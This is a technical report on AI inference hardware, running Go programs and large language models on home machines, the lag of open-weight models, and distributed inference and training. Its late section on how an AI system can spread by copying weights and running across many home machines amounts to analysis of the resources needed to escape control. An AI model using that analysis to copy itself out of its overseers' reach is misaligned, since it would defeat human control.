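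The lone user's rate of about 161 tokens a second is also far below what memory bandwidth alone would allow. Together, thirty-two Rubin GPUs can read 614 terabytes a second, enough in principle for almost 12,000 tokens a second from Kimi K3. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and adding more chips does not shorten the delay of each exchange.

### Why Google split its TPUs in 2026

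Training uses each weight for a great many tokens after every reading, so arithmetic speed matters most. Generating text depends more on memory and on short delays between chips. One design can do both jobs, as earlier TPUs did, but it will have too much of something for each of them. Gupta and Mugazambi compare the two chips that Google designed instead:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
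| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed, 4-bit | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network | three-dimensional grid | Boardfly |

The TPU 8i has a fifth less arithmetic speed but a third more memory and bandwidth. Its larger on-chip memory can hold part of the cache next to the arithmetic units, which can read it much faster there than from HBM. But Kimi K2's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, so the 384 megabytes of on-chip memory would hold only about 5,500 tokens. A long agent session therefore still relies mainly on HBM unless the software spreads its cache over many chips.

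The networks differ more than the chips do. The TPU 8t's grid suits exchanges between neighbours better than traffic between experts, because a message crossing a block of 8 by 8 by 16 chips may have to travel half the length of each row:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

Boardfly, the TPU 8i's network, puts four chips on each board, links eight boards into a group and connects up to 36 groups directly to one another through optical switches. With 1,024 chips, the longest route between any two is seven hops.

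A few hops matter because each token requires so many trips. In each of Kimi K3's 92 expert layers, the token goes out and the results come back, which makes 184 trips one after another. If each hop took half a microsecond and every trip took the longest route, the hops would add 1.5 milliseconds per token on the grid and 0.6 milliseconds on Boardfly. That alone would limit a user to about 680 tokens a second on the grid and about 1,550 on Boardfly. The delay matters much less with a large training batch, because the chips can work on other tokens while they wait.

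Google also added a circuit that combines partial results from different cores, which it says cuts the delay of that step to a fifth. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 80 per cent more inference per dollar than with Google's previous TPU, particularly for large mixtures of experts that have to respond quickly. Both new chips can still train and run models, but the split lowers the cost of each job. Google also recommends the TPU 8i for the stage after the main training in which the model generates answers. Google has kept the split in two further chips, which Vahdat (2026) announced in November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

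### Measuring inference capacity

If memory and communication between chips matter this much, operations per second are a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes account of all three. The index estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed set of agent tasks, relative to Nvidia's GB300.

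Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, though it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Memory may help explain the gap. In the trillion-weight example, eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and loading 500 gigabytes of weights leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 terabytes, so the same weights leave about 270 gigabytes per chip, or 15 times as much. By the same index, a GB300 in such a rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which has the same silicon but comes in linked groups of eight.

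SemiAnalysis measured a similar effect. Based on chip specifications and prices, the GB300 should generate at most 1.25 times as much text per dollar as its predecessor, the GB200. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, it generated 2.31 times as much. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the GB300's extra memory, which lets a rack run the model in an arrangement that does not fit on a GB200 rack.

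In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures are modelled for long agent sessions. The gain would probably be smaller for short conversations with a small model, which put less strain on memory and links.

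### AlphaGo's search and today's

AlphaGo became much stronger by running its network thousands of times before each move. Language models can also use extra inference on a problem. One model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more time because it generates tokens one at a time. Or many agents can work on the problem at once, which takes more hardware but not more time.

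OpenAI did the latter for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent.

The century is only a rough guide. Parallel agents duplicate some of each other's work, as AlphaGo's search threads did, so a single agent that learned from every failure might need fewer hours in total. It could also run faster on lightly loaded chips. If it gained as much as users did in the MLCommons results, where five requests ran at five times the speed of 1,536, the century would shrink to about 20 years. On the other hand, one agent might never think of an approach that one of 10,000 would try. If each agent independently has a chance p of solving a problem in the time available, the chance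 that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents will succeed. This only helps if there is a way to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. AlphaGo used its value network to judge positions during the search, and in mathematics a computer can check a formal proof.

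The 10,000 agents can share the same weights, so they do not need 10,000 copies of the model. Kimi K3's benchmark results give a sense of the scale, though OpenAI's model may be much larger. At 1,024 queries for every 32 Rubin GPUs, 10,000 agents would need about 310 GPUs, or between four and five racks, drawing about a megawatt. In 88 hours, the agents would generate about 130 billion tokens. Excluding prompt processing, this would take about 2.7 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the training run in the previous section.

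A single copy of such a model can therefore run far fewer agents than the system that solved the problem. On five TPU 8i chips, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro leave about 40 gigabytes of memory free, enough for one agent with a million tokens of text or about 14 with 100,000 each. A copy on 32 Rubin GPUs could run about a thousand agents, and would need 36 days to match the agent-hours that OpenAI's 10,000 agents completed in 88 hours.

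## What runs on a consumer machine

Whether a consumer machine can run a frontier system depends on whether it must run at a useful speed, and whether a different system of equal ability would count. A consumer machine can almost certainly run both AlphaGo and other Go programs of equal ability at a useful speed. A trillion-weight language model can run on a home computer, but it takes about two seconds per token, which is too slow for most purposes. Smaller models run quickly, and in 2025 the best of them matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests.

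### Consumer machines at the end of 2026

Three machines cover most of the range:

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | under $2,500, without the PC |
| Shared-memory desktop (Nvidia DGX Spark) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about $4,000 at launch |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | about 120 GB/s | about $1,000 |

Epoch AI gave the card's price in 2025. In a shared-memory machine, the CPU and GPU use the same memory, so the GPU can hold much larger models than a gaming card can, though it reads them more slowly. Apple's top laptops also have 128 GB of shared memory. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder considers machines costing $1,000 to $5,000, depending on their memory.

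*Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) lists the model sizes that fit on graphics cards with different amounts of memory. A card with 8 GB can hold a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, and one with 24 GB can hold 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. A model with 70 billion weights needs at least 48 GB, which is more than the RTX 5090 has.

All these machines can now have units for multiplying matrices, like the TPU's grid. Nvidia rates those in the RTX 5090 at 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second, nine times the peak of the first TPU and more than twice that of the four TPUs on which AlphaGo Zero played. Microsoft requires the neural processor in laptops with its Copilot+ label to perform at least 40 trillion operations a second, a little under half the peak of one first-generation TPU. Home machines therefore have plenty of the right kind of arithmetic unit, but they are short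 of memory for large language models.

### Go on a single graphics card

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method but not its weights, so other programmers had to train their own. Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a near-exact copy of the method, in October 2017, and volunteers supplied the training games. Leela Zero's last network, from 2021, has 40 residual blocks with 256 filters per layer and 47 million weights, about as many as AlphaGo Zero's larger network. At four bytes per weight, the file is about 190 megabytes, which any of the machines above can hold.

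Facebook built a second replica, ELF OpenGo. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) wrote that the cost of training and the lack of public code and models made DeepMind's work very difficult to reproduce or study. They trained the replica on 2,000 GPUs but used only one for playing.

Meta AI's *ELF OpenGo* reports that the program, running on that one GPU, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, including those ranked third and fifth. It searched about 80,000 positions in 50 seconds for each move, or 1,600 a second, while its opponents had no time limit. Facebook Research (2018) first announced the results when the score was 14 to 0, and also reported 198 wins in 200 games against the April 2018 version of Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo won all 27 of its games against Taiwanese professionals while searching only 2,000 positions a move, which takes little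 more than a second.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, which adds several improvements to DeepMind's method. Wu trained it in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. Its network had 20 blocks of 256 filters, the same size as AlphaZero's and ELF OpenGo's. On a single Nvidia V100, with nine seconds a move for each side, KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a lead of about 80 Elo points.

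The V100 is a data-centre GPU, but consumer cards can perform as well. Nvidia sold the same chip in a desktop card, the Titan V. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the newer A6000, a workstation card with the same type of chip as the 2020 RTX 3090 gaming card, produced KataGo games 1.7 times as fast as a V100.

The same paper estimates how KataGo's strength depends on the amount of search, using a later network with 40 blocks. One evaluation of that network takes 33.4 billion operations, which gives the times in the last column for a modest chip that sustains one teraflop:

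| Positions searched per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent | Time per move at one teraflop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Weak professional | 0.03 seconds |
| 8 | 3,063 | In the world's top 500 | 0.3 seconds |
| 128 | – | About where superhuman play begins | 4 seconds |
| 512 | 4,500 | Over 600 points above the top player | 17 seconds |

Even the ordinary laptop could therefore play superhuman Go at a comfortable pace. A V100 running ELF OpenGo's 20-block network processes about 1,800 positions a second. At the same arithmetic rate, the V100 would search 512 positions with the 40-block network in about 0.6 seconds, and an RTX 3090 would take about a third of a second.

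The ratings are indirect estimates, made by starting from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins, assuming that the program would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time, and adding up rating differences between programs. Winning 20 games out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true winning rate as low as 83 per cent, but even that rate would put ELF OpenGo about 275 points ahead of leading professionals on a single GPU.

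KataGo is also much weaker against an opponent built to exploit it. *Adversarial Policies* describes one such program, trained with 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo. It won 95.7 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions a move. This weakness comes from what the network learned, so a copy running in a data centre has it too.

DeepMind has never released AlphaGo Zero's network, so nobody outside the company can test whether these programs are as strong. *Adversarial Policies* judges the latest KataGo to be probably stronger, because it benefited from a long training run and four more years of research. Wu found that the last Leela Zero networks tested were well ahead of ELF OpenGo when both searched the same number of positions, although Leela Zero's network was twice as large and so took longer. The programs that run at home thus resemble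 AlphaGo Zero and probably match or surpass it. AlphaGo Zero would also run on a home machine if it were released, since its network is no larger than Leela Zero's.

### A trillion weights at home

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also keep the weights of their best language models secret, so only open-weight models can be used to test how a home computer runs a very large one. The trillion-weight example from the previous section takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, and the computer must read 16 GB of weights for each token. None of the three machines can hold the whole model in memory, but each can keep the file on a solid-state drive and fetch the experts it needs for each token.

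The estimates below assume that the drive reads 7 GB a second and that all experts are equally likely to be used. The room for weights is the memory left after the cache and other software, and it is approximate for the desktop and the laptop.

| | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark | 16 GB laptop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room for weights | 23 GB | 110 GB | 10 GB |
| Share of the trillion-weight model in memory | 5% | 22% | 2% |
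| Time per token, with the rest on the drive | 2.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Ceiling for a 27-billion-weight model in memory | 123 tokens/s | 19 tokens/s | does not fit |

The gaming card reads its own memory 256 times as fast as the drive, but this hardly helps when 95 per cent of the weights are on the drive. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 37 minutes. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and an answer of that length would take 12 hours. An agent that wrote 150,000 tokens during a job would take almost four days.

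Processing a long prompt is less of a problem, because one pass through the whole model file takes 71 seconds and can process thousands of tokens. Someone could give the model a long document in the evening and have a short reasoned answer the next morning.

Running models of this size at a normal speed takes much more expensive equipment. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) estimates a cost of £30,000 to £40,000 for a private system that could run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, another large Chinese open-weight model.

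### Offloading, quantisation and distillation

Keeping part of a model outside the GPU's memory is called offloading. It leaves the model unchanged and costs only speed, but the cost is high even when most of the model fits. A model with 70 billion weights, all of them active, takes up about 38 GB at 4 bits. Suppose that 28 GB fit on an RTX 5090 and the other 10 GB are in the PC's main memory, which supplies 50 GB a second. The time per token is then

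28 / 1,792 + 10 / 50 ≈ 0.22 seconds,

or fewer than 5 tokens a second. If the card could hold the whole model, the ceiling would be 47. About a quarter of the weights are in slow memory, and they account for more than 90 per cent of the time. Mixtures of experts suffer less, because the software can keep the layers that every token uses on the card and leave the experts, most of which are idle at any moment, in main memory.

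Quantisation keeps all the weights but rounds them. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, it takes up 14.6 GB, including the scaling factors stored with each block of weights, and fits on a 24 GB card. Four bits allow only 16 different values. If these were spread evenly between −1 and 1, they would be 0.13 apart, compared with 0.008 for 8-bit weights. The scaling factors reduce the rounding error by fitting the 16 values to the range of each block. In a block whose largest weight is 0.1, the values are 0.013 apart.

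Four-bit weights usually work well, but quality falls faster below that. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using a 27-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series in a small software business. The model's worst faults were endless loops and invented facts, which Ellis saw most in versions quantised to fit a consumer card. Rounding alone can't fit a trillion weights into the desktop's 110 GB, because that would allow only 0.88 bits per weight, and a weight needs at least one bit to take either of two values.

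Distillation produces a different system, a smaller network (the student) trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). DeepSeek did this with R1, its large reasoning model of January 2025, as teacher and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model as student. In Epoch AI's data, the student scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own chat version of the Qwen model scored 47. Both take up the same amount of memory, but the student had also learned to reason at length before answering, so part of its gain comes from spending more time on each question.

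A student model learns best what its training examples cover, and it may do much worse elsewhere. Some critics of open-weight models think this is why those models do better on tests than in practice.

### The lag of models that fit on one card

Home computers can eventually run systems as good as any given frontier model, so researchers measure how long that takes.

Epoch AI measured it for single gaming cards, with data up to August 2025. The researchers first worked out the largest model that each card could hold, allowing 0.54 bytes per weight, 6.6 gibibytes for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 for other software (a gibibyte is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte). For the RTX 4090, a 24 GB card, the sum is

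13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 gibibytes,

which just fits and corresponds to 27 billion weights. For the RTX 5090, the limit is about 40 billion. They then collected the scores of the best open models below these limits, fitted a straight line to the scores over time, fitted another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and took the average distance between the two lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
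| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between pairs of answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index when it came out in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights scored 53.

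The four measures overlap, because the Intelligence Index includes both question tests. The measure based on users' preferences has by far the longest lag. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

By assuming short text, the study also overstates how large a model the home machine can run when answers are long. For answers of 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates the cache at 15 gibibytes, which would lower the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion. However, the study left out offloading and stronger quantisation, which would allow larger models. Epoch AI expects that accepting the drawbacks of these methods would shorten the lag modestly.

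Small models have continued to improve since then. *The Hardware Stood Still* reports a calculation by Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the most memory Apple offered in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB, but the score of the best open model that fit in it rose from 10 to 47 points on one widely used index. Better models and software must account for nearly all of that gain.

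In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a factor of 3 to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. If the memory needed for a given score also fell by a factor of 3 a year, a model as capable as a 500 GB model would fit into the desktop's 110 GB after about a year and a half and onto the gaming card after nearly three. This estimate is rough, because the study measured prices rather than memory, and a mixture of experts saves much more computing than memory.

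### The lag of open-weight models of any size

Most measurements from 2026 cover open-weight models of all sizes, including those far too large to run at home. They give a lower limit for the lag on consumer machines, because the best model that fits on such a machine cannot be better than the best open model of any size.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies use only internally, so the frontier may be further ahead.

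Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Ergo fits on a consumer machine. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and takes up about 550 GB, which would need the memory of 18 RTX 5090s.

Other estimates of the lag range from four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. In its April evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag for hacking and other security tasks than Epoch AI found overall.

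The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Developers of open models may tune them more closely to public tests, or private tests may tend to cover harder skills.

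### Long tasks

Critics argue that even these figures understate the gap for agents, which may have to take hundreds of steps without a serious mistake. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, the first will succeed at a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their errors, which weakens the effect in practice, but a small difference on short questions can still become a large one on long tasks.

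The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some evidence of this in simulated attacks on computer networks, which require a model to combine many skills. Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. In one exercise, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than another closed model seven months older than itself. The gap between open and closed models was larger in these attacks than on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. AISI acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not searched for their best settings.

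Kimi K3 has the same weakness on difficult problems. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it performed well below the most recent frontier models and failed at the hardest levels of a test of writing working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Another explanation, from Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is that closed companies may be able to train their agents directly on feedback from many users, which developers of open models mostly lack.

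Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reply that open models are catching up to closed ones faster on agents than they did on earlier kinds of model. They divided the history of language models into three periods, chose tests that suited each, and ran most of the tests themselves. In the period of reasoning models, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed one. In the current period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. The tests for this period include long programming and research tasks.

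This measures how long open models took to match the best closed model at the start of the period. By then, companies had released better closed models, so matching Opus 4.5 does not mean matching the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues also say they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AISI reported that an open model matched Opus 4.5 after almost seven months, and Cloutier and colleagues reported that one passed it after about five. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Mozilla adds that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

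A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of task that the best public models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, and has reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a model that is m months behind can manage tasks shorter by a factor of

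2^(m / 3.6).

The factor is 1.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days, about 3 for a lag of six months, and 10 for a year. If it followed the same trend, a home model a year behind the frontier would therefore succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.7 hours. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, judged that model to be about six months behind and made the same point, that the lag had shortened but "the months are denser now".

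The evidence for long tasks on home machines comes mostly from individual users. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, used a Mac with 64 GB of memory for programming tasks such as splitting a script into modules and writing tests. With Google's Gemma 4, Boykis got about 75 per cent of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. That version of Gemma 4 has 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion per token, so the Mac reads about 2 GB for each token.

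Hegghammer spent £1,500 on two used RTX 3090s, which have 48 GB of memory between them. In October 2026, the best model they could run at a good speed was Qwen 3.8 27B, at more than 50 tokens a second. Hegghammer rates it above any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could do about 70 per cent of the jobs he uses agents for. But he often cannot tell in advance which 70 per cent, so he hesitates to rely on it for important work under time pressure. He also found that the gap between local and data-centre models grew when agents became common in late 2025, because weaker models struggled to use tools.

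Ellis had a better machine, with a workstation card that costs far more than a gaming card. It paid for itself within two or three months on work that suited the model, but Ellis would not leave the model to work unsupervised.

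## Copying a system over a network, and spreading one over many machines

An AI system can spread over the internet by being copied to another machine or by running across many machines at once. A home connection can transfer even a very large model within a few days, but how well the copy works depends on the machine that receives it. Separate machines can also run one model together over the internet, but slowly, because every token has to pass through all of them in turn.

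### Moving the files

The time to move a file follows from its size and the speed of the link:

seconds = bytes × 8 / bits per second

The table applies this to systems from earlier sections. The slowest link, 60 megabits a second, is a typical home upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Files | Size | 60 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 10 Gb/s |
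| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go network, 8 million weights at 8 bits | 8 MB | 1 second | 0.6 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| Leela Zero's last network | 190 MB | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 14.6 GB | 32 minutes | 19 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Trillion-weight model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 19 hours | 11 hours | under 7 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 52 hours | 31 hours | 19 minutes |
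| Optimiser state for a trillion weights | 12 TB | 19 days | 11 days | 2.7 hours |

Only someone who wants to resume the original training run needs the optimiser state. Real transfers take somewhat longer than these figures, because other traffic shares the line. On the average cable modem of 2016, at 6 megabits a second, the 500 GB model would have taken almost eight days to transfer.

The delay of the link hardly matters here. If data takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, the 11-hour download finishes 50 milliseconds later.

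### What a working copy needs

A copy of the weights does nothing on its own. A working copy also needs:

- a description of the network's layers and, for a language model, the table that turns text into tokens. These files are small and usually come with the weights.
- a program that runs the network. The page for dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a small open-weight model, gives commands that start one such program, SGLang, which loads the weights and waits for prompts.
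- the software around the network. For a Go program this is the tree search, which was worth 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero. For an agent, it is the program that carries out the model's requests to use tools and returns the results.
- a machine with enough memory and speed.

The copy also needs the text so far if it is to continue a job the original began. After 200,000 tokens, Kimi K2's cache is about 14 GB and would take 19 minutes to send over a 100-megabit line. The tokens themselves take up less than a megabyte, so sending them and having a fast machine rebuild the cache is quicker. Two TPU 8i chips could rebuild it in a couple of seconds, by the earlier estimate of their prompt speed.

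The machine is usually the hardest item on the list to supply. The 500 GB model takes 11 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. In that time, two TPU 8i chips could generate up to 43 million tokens for one user, while the gaming PC in the previous section, which keeps most of the model on its drive, would generate about 18,000. A link 100 times faster would cut the download to under seven minutes, but the PC would still take 2.2 seconds per token.

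File size therefore slows copying but seldom prevents it. The destination's hardware is the greater constraint, though neither is much of an obstacle for a Go program.

### One model on many machines

If no single machine has enough memory for a model, several machines can each hold part of it. But they need to avoid fetching weights from one another as they work, because a network connection is much slower than memory. A TPU 8t reads its memory at 6,528 gigabytes a second, about 520,000 times as fast as a 100-megabit line carries data. The trillion-weight model uses 16 GB of weights per token, and sending them over that line would take 21 minutes.

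Each machine instead keeps a few consecutive layers in its own memory and passes on only the output of its last layer. If that output is 7,000 two-byte numbers, it takes up 14 kilobytes and crosses a 100-megabit line in about a millisecond. The delay is then much more important than the bandwidth:

time per token ≈ number of trips × delay per trip + time to send the outputs and read the weights

Suppose that 16 homes each hold a sixteenth of the 500 GB model, about 31 GB, and that a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one home to the next. The delays add up to

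16 × 0.05 = 0.8 seconds a token.

If every home has a DGX Spark, the shared-memory desktop from the previous section, reading the weights and sending the outputs add about 0.08 seconds. Together the machines generate just over one token a second, twice as fast as a single DGX Spark that fetches most of the model from its drive. At that speed, an agent would take about a day and a half to write 150,000 tokens.

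Splitting the model across fewer homes would speed it up, but faster internet connections would barely help. Five DGX Sparks have enough memory for the whole model, and with five trips per token they could generate about three tokens a second. Dividing a model by experts would be much slower. Kimi K3 would need 184 trips to and from its experts for each token, which would take more than nine seconds at 50 milliseconds a trip.

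Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this arrangement with a system called Petals in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). They ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs, many had gaming cards, and their connections ran at 100 to 1,000 megabits a second. Petals generated 0.83 tokens a second. A single GPU that fetched the weights from its computer's main memory could have generated at most 0.18, even if its arithmetic took no time.

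They also varied the network in a controlled test with three servers:

| Bandwidth | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit/s | under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| 100 megabits/s | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| 100 megabits/s | 100 ms | 1.23 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth reduced the speed by 3 per cent. The longer delay reduced it by 26 per cent, adding 0.21 seconds per token. The formula gives 0.2 seconds, because each token makes four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: from the user to the first server, on to the other two, and back. With 12 smaller servers, the same change in delay added 0.95 seconds, but the formula gives only 0.65. The estimate for 16 homes is therefore probably optimistic.

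Home computers also drop out without warning, and the part of the cache they hold is lost. In Petals, the user's machine keeps a record of everything it has sent to each server, so a replacement server can rebuild the lost part. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model with one message in 100 failing. Over 1,024 tokens, Petals averaged 2.2 tokens a second, compared with 10.7 when nothing failed. A system that restarted after every failure had not finished after an hour.

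The project page for BigScience's *Petals* gives higher speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights and up to 4 for one with 180 billion. Guessing several tokens ahead, as data centres do, should help even more over slow networks, because one round of trips between machines can then yield several tokens. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this technique with a model split between the user's device and a single cloud server.

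A pool like this is better suited to many users than to one. The hardware in each of the 16 homes is busy for about 4 milliseconds per token and idle the rest of the time, so it could process other users' tokens in between. That would raise total output without making any one answer arrive sooner.

### Games played by volunteers

The self-play games that train a Go program need far less communication, because they are independent of one another. After each game, a computer sends back the moves played and, for each move, the proportions in which the search tried the options. For a 150-move game with 362 options at each move (361 points and a pass), that is about 54,000 numbers, or 0.2 megabytes. A home internet connection uploads this in a thirtieth of a second, while a good graphics card takes several minutes to play the game at AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations a move.

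Volunteers trained Leela Zero in this way from November 2017 to February 2021, usually with more than 500 computers taking part. The first network had only one layer.

The early pace was slow. In December 2017, Milos claimed in the forum thread *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo* that a constant 1,000 volunteers had needed a month to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero played in three hours. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or about 200,000 every three hours. Spread over a month, 200,000 games is only about seven a day per volunteer, so either most of the computers were slow or seldom switched on, or the claim was too pessimistic. Even at that rate, the volunteers would have matched the 4.9 million games in two years, and the project lasted more than three.

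Milos was arguing that ordinary hardware could not repeat DeepMind's results for years, and put the time for one gaming card to repeat a 12-hour AlphaZero run at 1,000 years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, replied that it would take 34. Coulom assumed that a first-generation TPU was worth five such cards:

5,000 TPUs × 5 × 12 hours = 300,000 hours

A thousand volunteers with one card each would finish that in under two weeks if the cards ran nonstop, but real volunteers are slower. When a chess version of Leela Zero started in 2018, it was expected to take about a year to do the work AlphaZero had done in half a day.

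Separate machines can also share the stage of language-model training that resembles self-play. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, each new version of such a model is 64 GB and takes 85 minutes to send over a 100-megabit line. Machines in this kind of training therefore keep generating answers with weights a few versions old while the new ones arrive.

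### Training with fewer exchanges

The main training of a language model is harder to spread out, because the chips normally combine their gradients after every step. Epoch AI calculated that over home connections of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. The 235,000 exchanges in the training run would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges:

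1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the weights they started from, and begin again.

If a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.44 and 0.48, the average change is −0.04 and both continue from 0.46. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that averaging with momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

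With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send a 500th of the data, and quality fell only slightly in the DiLoCo tests. But the loss grows with the number of sites. In later tests that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster for the same result, though nobody has tried anything close to that number.

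Later methods shrink the remaining data or spread out its transfer. Sites can round the changes to a few bits, or send only the largest ones and save the rest for a later exchange. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, so that training continues during the transfer.

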